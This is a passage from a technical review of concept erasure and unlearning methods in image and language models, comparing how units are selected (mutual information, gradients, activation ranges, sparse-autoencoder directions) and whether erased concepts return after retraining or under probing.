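$$\tilde h = h-\lambda\,(I-P)\,d$$

For example, suppose $h$ is (5, 6), $d$ is (3, 4) and the only coupled feature points along the first axis. Subtracting $d$ directly gives (2, 2), which also changes the first coordinate. The projection removes the first component of $d$, leaving (0, 4), so with $\lambda = 1$ the result is (5, 2). Shi and colleagues use $\lambda = 3$, which gives (5, −6) and so reverses the second coordinate instead of just removing it.

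The projection guarantees that the protected part of $h$ does not change, so its MI with the target concept does not change either. If the coupled features predict the target, the edited activations still contain information about it, and the erasure is imperfect in the information-theoretic sense, although an image model may stop drawing the concept.

The tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 count the exposed body parts that an automatic detector finds in images from I2P, a set of prompts prone to producing inappropriate content:

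| Edit | Detections | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | 31.34 | – |
| Suppress target features only | 17 | 30.87 | 16.64 |
| Suppress coupled features only | 604 | 29.95 | 25.86 |
| OrthoEraser | 5 | 31.33 | 1.15 |

Suppressing the coupled features removed only 42 detections but lowered the CLIP score by 1.39. Suppressing as many random features as there were target features removed 48. A feature can therefore overlap strongly with the target and still be a poor choice for editing. Such a feature could also have high MI with the concept label, but Shi and colleagues did not measure this.

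The evidence for the projection is weaker. The figures for suppressing only the target features are identical to those for SNCE, an earlier method that edits a few autoencoder features, so Shi and colleagues may have reused SNCE's results instead of running their own method without the projection. The FID comparison is also uncertain. They describe FID as the distance from the original model's images, which makes a value of 1.15 plausible. The unedited model has an FID of 14.04 on COCO in the Forget-It-All tests. If the competitors' figures come from comparisons with photographs, the large gap in FID means little. CLIP scores are a safer comparison, and the gain over SNCE on them is 0.46 points.

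### Choosing weights again after every step

TRuST, the method in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, chooses its units again after every training step, whereas Forget-It-All and OrthoEraser choose theirs once, before the edit. TRuST generates an image of the concept, computes the CLIP score between the image and the prompt, and takes the derivative of that score with respect to each weight in the cross-attention query, key and value matrices. It selects a weight if the size of its derivative exceeds the average by more than two standard deviations. Unlike MI, this derivative accounts for what the rest of the model does with the weight's output.

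Training then changes only the qualifying weights. One version penalises the number of these weights, and the other penalises how sensitive the model's noise prediction is to them. Both add a preservation term that penalises errors on ordinary images. As printed, the penalty on the number of weights cannot guide training, because the derivative of a count is zero almost everywhere. The implementation presumably uses a smooth substitute.

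With the count penalty, TRuST reduced the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity from 17.9% to 0.11%. Its CLIP score fell only from 31.3 to 30.95, and its FID changed by 0.016. SalUn, which selects weights once by the derivative of the noise-prediction error, reached 2%, but its CLIP score was 26.2 and its FID changed by 27.31. The two methods also use different scores and training objectives, so these differences do not isolate the effect of reselecting weights. A variant of SalUn that reselects its weights at every step is a better test. It needed 900 steps, compared with 1,300 for the original SalUn and 100 for TRuST, and it did less damage to other concepts than the original.

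A simpler experiment in the paper bears more directly on whether localised units are the right ones to remove. The researchers zeroed the selected units without any training:

- Zeroing 23 units selected for Van Gogh removed his style, but it also damaged images of unrelated subjects, such as a realistic picture of a man.
- Zeroing 14 units selected for "dog" left the model still able to draw dogs.

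The Van Gogh units were not exclusive to the style, and the dog units were not necessary for drawing dogs. The researchers attribute the second result to information about dogs being spread across the network. The unit counts seem too small to be counts of single weights, since one key matrix contains hundreds of thousands of weights. They also plot derivatives averaged over attention heads, so a "concept neuron" in this experiment may be larger than a single weight.

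Even when fine-tuning the selected units, the researchers needed the preservation term to protect related concepts. Without it, removing dogs also damaged images of cats, but not those of mountains or rocks. In another test, they removed Van Gogh's style and then asked for various objects in that style. The score for the style's presence fell from 0.883 to 0.183, but the score for the requested objects also fell, from 0.933 to 0.817. The object losses mostly involved flowers, trees and other natural subjects that Van Gogh often painted.

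### Comparing data to forget with data to keep

Language-model researchers have tried ways of including the cost to other abilities in the score. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, rank neurons by the ratio

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{\text{importance of } n \text{ on data to forget}}{\text{importance of } n \text{ on data to keep}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. One of their four measures of importance is how often the neuron's activation is above zero. With that measure, the ratio uses the same on-off frequencies as MI but can rank neurons very differently:

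| On for data to forget | On for data to keep | Ratio | MI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.278 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.278 |
| 1% | 0.05% | 20 | 0.004 |

The ratios ignore $\varepsilon$, and the MI figures assume equal amounts of both kinds of data. The neuron that is active mostly on data to keep ranks last by the ratio, which suits an editor who plans to silence neurons. The rare neuron ranks first because silencing it has little effect on the data to keep. But silencing it also affects only 1% of the data to forget, so an editor would need to silence many such neurons.

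The main experiments use average absolute activation instead of frequency. They prune 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time and recalculate the scores after each round, which worked slightly better than pruning everything at once. For OPT with 6.7 billion parameters, pruning that reduced accuracy on computer code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. Stopping earlier reduced accuracy by about 35% on code and 5% on general text. In three of four smaller models, feed-forward neurons separated the two abilities better than attention neurons did, which is consistent with the better results of feed-forward pruning in Forget-It-All.

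### Editing only part of a neuron's range

All of these pruning methods remove a unit for every input. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, argue that this is too coarse, because one neuron can respond to several concepts with activations of different sizes. They first compared three rankings by zeroing the top 30% of neurons in one layer of GPT-2, which they had trained to recognise six emotions. Averaging the published results over the six emotions gives:

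| Ranking | Accuracy lost on the target emotion | Accuracy lost on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Size of activation for the target | 73 points | 12 points |
| Difference in means | 48 points | 8 points |
| Weights of a linear classifier | 12 points | 7 points |

Ranking neurons with a classifier trained to predict the emotion worked worst for removing it. One reason is that zeroing changes a neuron by the full size of its activation, so ranking by activation picks the neurons that zeroing will change most, whether or not they are specific to the target emotion.

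Their method, NeuronLens, keeps the activation ranking but zeroes a neuron only when its activation is within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the target concept. If activations are normally distributed, this range covers 98.8% of target inputs. How many other inputs it covers depends on how well the neuron separates the concepts. The next table assumes two equally common classes with equal standard deviations (SDs), and gives MI for a midway threshold:

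| Distance between class means | On-off MI (bits) | Other inputs within the target's range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 0.109 | 93% |
| 2 SDs | 0.369 | 69% |
| 3 SDs | 0.646 | 31% |
| 5 SDs | 0.946 | 0.6% |

For a weakly informative neuron, restricting the edit to a range is almost the same as silencing the neuron completely. MI could help identify neurons where a restricted edit would protect other concepts.

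Haider and colleagues tested the method in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B on several text-classification tasks. The clearest reductions in interference were in GPT-2 and Llama:

| Model and task | Target loss, whole neuron | Target loss, range only | Other classes' loss, whole neuron | Other classes' loss, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
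| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |
| Llama, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |

All figures in the table are percentage points of accuracy. The target losses are nearly equal, so these comparisons are fairer than ones in which the gentler edit also removes less. Editing only the range reduced the damage in every row, but the Llama edits still destroyed most of the model's ability on other encyclopedia topics. The result also depends on the measure. For GPT-2 on news topics, editing only the range reduced the loss of accuracy but raised the average loss of confidence in the other classes from 16.3 to 22.3 points.

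Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, replace the all-or-nothing range with a gradual reduction. Let $f_m(x)$ be the density of a neuron's activation at $x$ for concept $m$. With $k$ equally likely concepts, the posterior probability of the target concept $c$ is

$$\pi_c(x) = \frac{f_c(x)}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} f_m(x)}$$

Within the same range of 2.5 standard deviations, the method multiplies the activation by $1-\pi_c(x)$. If the target's density is 0.3 at an activation of 4 and the only other concept's density is 0.1, the posterior $\pi_c(x)$ is 0.75 and the activation falls to 1. NeuronLens would set it to zero. If the densities were equal, the activation would fall only to 2.

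Fereidouni and colleagues report that this method increased perplexity less than any of the others they tested, while removing the target about as well. They measured selectivity as the target's loss minus the average loss of other concepts. On that measure, suppression by posterior probability did better on sparse autoencoder features than on the original neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, while silencing whole units did so in only 19. The cleaner autoencoder features thus helped consistently only when the edit accounted for how each feature's activations varied between concepts.

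Their measure of how well a neuron separates concepts is closely related to MI. It starts from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the activation over all concepts minus its average entropy within each concept. With equally likely concepts, this equals the MI between the real-valued activation $a$ and the concept label $C$, so the normalised score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{I(a;C)}{\log_2 k}}$$

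A neuron with a score of 0.405 on 14 concepts therefore carries about 0.62 bits out of a possible 3.81. That score was the average for Gemma-2-2B's original neurons on encyclopedia topics, compared with 0.621 and 0.680 for two autoencoders. The autoencoders may benefit from a special rule that gives a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one concept. A feature active on only a few inputs can get the top score this way, although its on-off MI would be close to zero.

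These results link higher MI to more selective editing, but only by comparing whole sets of units. Autoencoder features also differ from ordinary neurons in sparsity and number. To test MI as a guide for choosing units, the researchers would have to compare edits to high-MI and low-MI units within the same representation.

### Which comparisons are fair

Comparisons within one paper are usually safer than comparisons between papers, even on the same benchmark. The papers on Forget-It-All and OrthoEraser both count nudity detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P prompts, but their figures for the same methods differ greatly:

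| Method | Forget-It-All paper | OrthoEraser paper |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 743 | 646 |
| UCE | 182 | 186 |
| ESD | 315 | 121 |
| SPM | 229 | 56 |
| Ablating Concepts | 838 | 95 |

The papers' own methods score 32 and 5, but their baselines differ too much to tell from these numbers which method is better. Both scores are counts of body parts, while TRuST reports the share of prompts that produce nudity, so its results are not comparable with either.

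Forget-It-All and ScaPre are easier to compare because the papers share authors, the Stable Diffusion 1.5 model and much of the evaluation, and their unedited models score almost the same. ScaPre did better on the ten object classes (0.8% accuracy compared with 1.9%), while Forget-It-All did better on nudity (37 detections compared with 56). But judging by the published command, ScaPre's nudity result may not involve MI. The methods also edit different layers in different ways, so even the object results are not a direct comparison of MI with the contrast score. Deng and colleagues cite ScaPre but leave it out of their tables.

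The published comparisons for OrthoEraser, TRuST and NeuronLens also include no version that selects units by MI. For Forget-It-All, simply replacing the score with MI would not work, because a single weight's signal is its input channel's activation multiplied by a constant. With a threshold that scales in the same way, on-off MI would be identical for every weight leaving that channel and could not rank them. A direct test would therefore have to use each score to select whole channels instead of single weights.

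## Tests after the edit: whether localisation helped and whether the concept came back

Even if an edit stops a model from producing a concept, editing other channels might have worked just as well, in which case the score used to select the original channels contributed nothing. Researchers test this by making the same edit elsewhere in the network and comparing the results. The network might also still contain the concept, with only one route to the output blocked. To check, researchers retrain the edited model or probe its activations. None of the studies below ranked units by on-off MI, so they provide only indirect evidence about that score.

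### Causal tracing and the success of an edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the layer that carries a fact is the best layer in which to change it. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. To locate a fact by causal tracing, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from giving the correct answer. Then they copied the activations of five adjacent feed-forward layers from a run without noise into the noisy run. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that the copied activations restore. For example, when the fact was the location of the Space Needle, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Layers that brought it back to 0.462 would have a tracing effect of 0.5.

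They then used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one feed-forward matrix, to make the model give a chosen false answer. The rewrite score is the rise in that answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

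ROME's high success rate limits what this result can show. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so any localisation score had little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks and editing methods, including erasing a fact by minimising the probability of the true answer. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left more variance for the tracing effect to explain, but adding the tracing effect never raised the explained variance by more than 3.2 percentage points.

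Hase and colleagues suggest that information accumulates over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing would then identify where the model carries a fact, but not where an edit would best change the output. The result is discouraging for MI because MI, unlike causal tracing, does not involve intervening in the network. However, they compared whole layers, while the ablation evidence for MI concerns the ranking of neurons within one layer.

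### Chosen places against random ones

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared smaller units, each consisting of one feed-forward neuron's vector of output weights. They call this a value vector, but it is unrelated to the values in cross-attention. They used two language models trained on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and tried to make each model forget a tenth of that material.

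Three published methods ranked the vectors by their relevance to that tenth. Lee and colleagues updated only the top 10% of vectors in each ranking, and compared the results with updating a random 10%. Because a stronger edit forgets more and retains less, they measured the whole trade-off between the two over the course of training. Higher values are better:

| Vectors updated | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
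|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

Poor rankings could explain this, so Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they knew the right location. They trained a model on the answers it should keep. Then they taught it the remaining answers while updating only a random tenth of the value vectors, which confined the new knowledge to those vectors. They then tried to remove that knowledge by updating either the same vectors or an equally large random set from the rest of the model.

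Using the true location instead of a random one made no significant difference with any of four unlearning objectives. With one objective, Llama scored 0.619 for the true location and 0.625 for the random one. Five runs per condition are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the average gap in this measure never exceeded 0.018. If the aim is only to change the output, even an MI score that identified the right channels perfectly might not improve the edit.

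Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, ran a similar comparison on image classifiers. They used SalUn, which updates the weights with the largest derivatives for the class to be forgotten, and varied only the choice of weights. The class was equally recoverable from the network's internal representation whether they updated SalUn's selection, a random selection of the same size, or all the weights.

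They attribute this to the training objective, which had already concentrated the update. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, about 92% of the squared gradient was in the final layers before any selection. SalUn also chose largely the same weights for different classes. An MI-based selection could fail in the same way if it picks channels that the training objective barely changes.

There is also evidence in favour of localisation. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) removes knowledge of particular people from models that handle both images and text. Updating the feed-forward layers with the largest causal effects was the only choice that combined substantial forgetting with good retention. Updating middle-ranked layers removed too little, and updating random or bottom-ranked layers removed the target knowledge only along with knowledge the model should have kept. Attention layers also had a strong causal-tracing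 peak, but updating them barely reduced the knowledge, so the choice of module mattered as well as the causal score.

*Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) reports that updating selected weight tensors did less collateral damage than updating the whole model under each of three objectives. This supports restricting an edit, but not necessarily the ranking, because updating randomly selected tensors might also have done less damage. The paper argues that the choice of tensors matters more than their number, citing its finding that adding eight lower-ranked tensors to the best 96 weakened forgetting. However, the number of correct answers rose only from 37 to 39 out of 150, which could easily be chance.

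### Known storage locations and later retraining

Lee and colleagues did not test whether the forgotten answers would return after further training. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) measured both the location of the edit and what happened after retraining. They taught language models personal details of invented people, and when training on the text about each group of people, they updated only a random 5% of the eligible weights, chosen for that group. They then checked whether unlearning methods changed the weights that stored the details to be forgotten. They measured this with localisation precision, an AUC that gives the probability that a random storage weight gets a higher change score than a random weight from elsewhere. A method that ignored location would score 0.5.

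For email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, the best existing method, SimNPO, had a precision of 0.515 but suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that was given the location of the storage weights. The oracle's precision was 0.915, which is unsurprising because it could change only those weights.

Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on other people's details and counted how many of 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once in 200 attempts. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, while MemFlex and AlphaEdit, two methods that choose their own locations, leaked many. But for numerical details such as phone numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle.

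Together with the results of Lee and colleagues, this suggests that location may matter little for suppressing an output but more for keeping it suppressed. LACUNA does not prove this, because its oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods. Training a random set of weights of the same size with the oracle's objective would separate the effect of location from that of the objective.

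### Relearning after the best neurons are gone

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, removed neurons associated with location names from three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They had first trained the models to recognise names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked all neurons in a model with the difference-in-means method of Antverg and Belinkov, set the weights of the top half to zero, and trained the model again on the same task. In a separate test on DistilGPT2, they removed the same number of neurons at random. The table gives F1 scores for all types of name:

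| Stage | DistilBERT, top half removed | DistilGPT2, top half removed | DistilGPT2, random half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained nearly all of its performance within two epochs (passes through the training data). The pruning was not specific to locations, because F1 fell about as much for location names (94.9%) as for all names together (96%). In DistilGPT2, removing the neurons most associated with locations did much less damage than removing random ones. The ranking had therefore not identified the neurons that model most depended on, although the measure covers all names and so shows little about locations in particular.

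Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again after retraining to see where the concept had reappeared. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the highly ranked neurons fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2 the concept became more evenly distributed. Because half of a model's neurons always count as highly ranked, these shares can show which layers the concept is concentrated in, but not how strongly the retrained model represents it.

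Neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something similar before. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and after retraining it also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus". Lo and colleagues caution that the relation between old and new concepts is loose. An MI ranking made before the edit would probably have given such a neuron a low score for locations, so the editor would have left it in place.

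A later study, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), found a different kind of recovery. Training on corrupted data had disrupted the attention heads and feed-forward layers that a model used to compare numbers. After three epochs of training on the original data, the same components had resumed their original roles, perhaps because they had not been permanently removed.

Fast relearning does not prove that a trace of the concept survived. Lo and colleagues' retraining data contained labelled location names, so even a model that had never learned about locations could have learned from it. *Lost but not erased* (2026) supplies the missing control by comparing speech models that had been trained on German and then switched to French with models that had never encountered German. The first group relearned German faster than the second learned it. Replacing the earliest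 layers with those of a model without German consistently reduced this advantage the most, which places much of the trace there.

### Editing directions instead of neurons

Zeroing a whole neuron also removes what it does for other concepts. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents PISCES, a method that removes a direction from each neuron's output weights and keeps the rest.

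It uses a sparse autoencoder to describe these weights as a combination of features. To find the features for a concept such as Harry Potter, the editor looks at which words each feature makes more or less likely, and keeps those with mostly relevant words. Let $m_f^i$ be the amount of feature $f$ in the output weights of neuron $i$, and $\hat m_f$ the largest amount in any neuron of the layer. PISCES edits neuron $i$ if

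$$m_f^i \ge \tau\,\hat m_f$$

and replaces $m_f^i$ with $-\mu\,\hat m_f$, where $\tau$ sets how many neurons the edit reaches and $\mu$ sets its strength. With a largest amount of 10, $\tau = 0.5$ and $\mu = 2$, a neuron with 6 would get −20, and a neuron with 4 would stay as it was. PISCES then converts the features back into ordinary weights.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed 11 concepts from two models and compared PISCES with four other methods. They asked 50 questions about each concept to measure efficacy. To measure specificity, they used questions on similar subjects, such as *Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter, and a general-knowledge test, MMLU. For robustness, they retrained the edited model on text about the concept, after taking out passages that answered the test questions, and asked the questions again. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages of the unedited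 model's score:

| Method | Questions on the concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Questions on the concept, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

Before retraining, the differences between RMU and PISCES were well within the margins of error. A clear difference appeared only after retraining, when accuracy returned to 93% of its original level with RMU and 65% with PISCES. Even so, PISCES lost most of its effect. In the other model, Gemma 2 2B, accuracy with PISCES rose from 14.3% to 51.5% after retraining. MEMIT had a similar result there, at 52.1%, but its edit had also reduced the model's general knowledge to 57% of the original level.

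PISCES chooses features by their effect on the output, not by what activates them, so it can select different units than MI does, as the "weather" detector in OPT illustrates. PISCES also depends on the autoencoder having found suitable features. It worked well for baseball and golf but less well for uranium, which had no clear features. None of the four other methods edits whole neurons chosen by a score, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from editing directions instead of neurons.

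### Which changes survive retraining

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, offer a reason why some edits last longer. The gradient for a weight $W_{ij}$ has the activation $x_j$ of its input channel as a factor. If that channel is inactive on the retraining data, the weight does not change and an edit to it survives. This protection weakens if the retraining data include the forgotten material, because that material activates the channel again.

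They score each weight by its size multiplied by a ratio like that of Pochinkov and Schoots:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{\text{forget}}}{x_j^{\text{retain}}+\varepsilon}$$

where the two $x_j$ are the sizes of the input channel's activations on data to forget and data to keep. Swapping the two gives $R_{ij}$, the weight's relative importance for data to keep. If $D$ contains the squared change to every weight, their measure of an edit is

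$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F,D) - \cos(R,D)$$

FRAG is high if the edit mainly changed weights that matter for the forgotten data. Over 30 edited models, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge that retraining brought back, compared with −0.36 for the overall size of the edit. Without the models that Chen and colleagues edited with their own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

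Their own method, FRP, zeroes the weights that have a high $F$ and a low $R$. The next table compares three edits to Llama 3.2 1B that left it with similar general ability. "Memorisation" measures how little of a forgotten answer the model needs to see to complete it. Retraining used both forgotten and retained data.

| Model | Memorisation after the edit | After retraining | General ability after the edit | After retraining |
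|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, a fine-tuning method | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.487 | 0.600 |
| Selective pruning | 0.124 | 0.237 | 0.486 | 0.520 |
| FRP | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.494 | 0.526 |
| Never trained on the forgotten data | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 | 0.597 |

The pruned models regained less of the forgotten knowledge, but their general ability also stayed below normal, while NPO's recovered fully. Part of the pruned models' resistance may therefore come from lasting damage. *RepSelect* (2026) reports a better compromise from confining the edit to directions that ordinary data rarely use. At equal general ability, its reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers, measured after retraining, was 4 to 40 times that of the strongest competitors.

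A high MI score for an output channel does not protect its row in this way, because the factor $x_j$ comes from the input channels, which feed every row of the matrix. To make a lasting change, an editor would have to score the input channels instead and check the counts to find those that are inactive on neutral inputs.

### Probing the whole layer

Retraining takes time and can teach the model the concept, so a more direct test is to train a probe for the concept on the edited model's activations. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), linear probes recovered classes that image classifiers had apparently forgotten, because unlearning had mainly changed the final classifier and left the representation below it intact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports a similar result for language models, using a text decoder trained on each layer and tested on a held-out part of the forgotten data.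 In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), Hong, Yu and colleagues examined the weights and argued that behavioural tests alone are not enough.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) points out that probe accuracy needs a reference for comparison. In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026), a linear probe reached 83.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a model retrained without the data to be forgotten, and a nonlinear probe reached 86.7%. Features learned from other data were apparently enough for the probes to succeed. An edited model with a linear probe accuracy of 83% would therefore be no worse than a retrained one by this measure.

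A probe's results also depend on its training data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) trains its probe on all classes, including the forgotten one, so the probe could construct that class from general features. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test on a model trained on sequences from an artificial grammar. It trains the probe only on sequences with rules the model should keep and tests it on sequences with deleted rules, so the probe can succeed only if the model still represents both in the same way. The study runs this test after every layer and reports the highest accuracy, to avoid missing a layer that still contains the deleted rules.

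After an edit based on MI, probing the whole layer would help distinguish three ways the concept could persist or return. First, it may be spread over many weakly informative channels. In the earlier example, the sum of 100 weak channels classifies 84% of inputs correctly. Silencing any 50 of them still leaves a difference of 1.41 standard deviations in the sum, enough to classify 76% correctly. Second, channels with low scores may hold another copy of the concept. Exact duplicates get the same score, so the copies a ranking misses are in other layers, hidden by a poorly chosen threshold, or carried by channels only jointly, as in an exclusive-or. Third, the edit may have removed the concept completely, and the model may have rebuilt it from related units.

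| What happened | Probe right after the edit | Channels the probe needs | Relearning, compared with a model that never learned the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over weak channels | Above the reference | Many | Probably faster |
| Missed copy | Above the reference | Few | Probably faster |
| Regrowth from related units | At the reference | – | About equally fast |

The baseline is the same probe applied to a model trained without the concept but with related ones. The probe has to be nonlinear to find copies of the concept that channels carry jointly, and the editor has to probe other layers to find copies there. To test whether the model still uses what the probe finds, the editor could shift the remaining channels along the direction the probe found and check whether the concept reappears in the output.

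In a text-to-image model, the probe should examine the keys and values after the edit, not the text embeddings. Editing the key and value matrices leaves the text encoder unchanged, so the embeddings contain the concept as clearly as before. A probe on the keys and values could show that the edited matrices no longer transmit it. But later fine-tuning of those matrices could restore the concept from the embeddings, and measuring how quickly it returns requires a retraining test.
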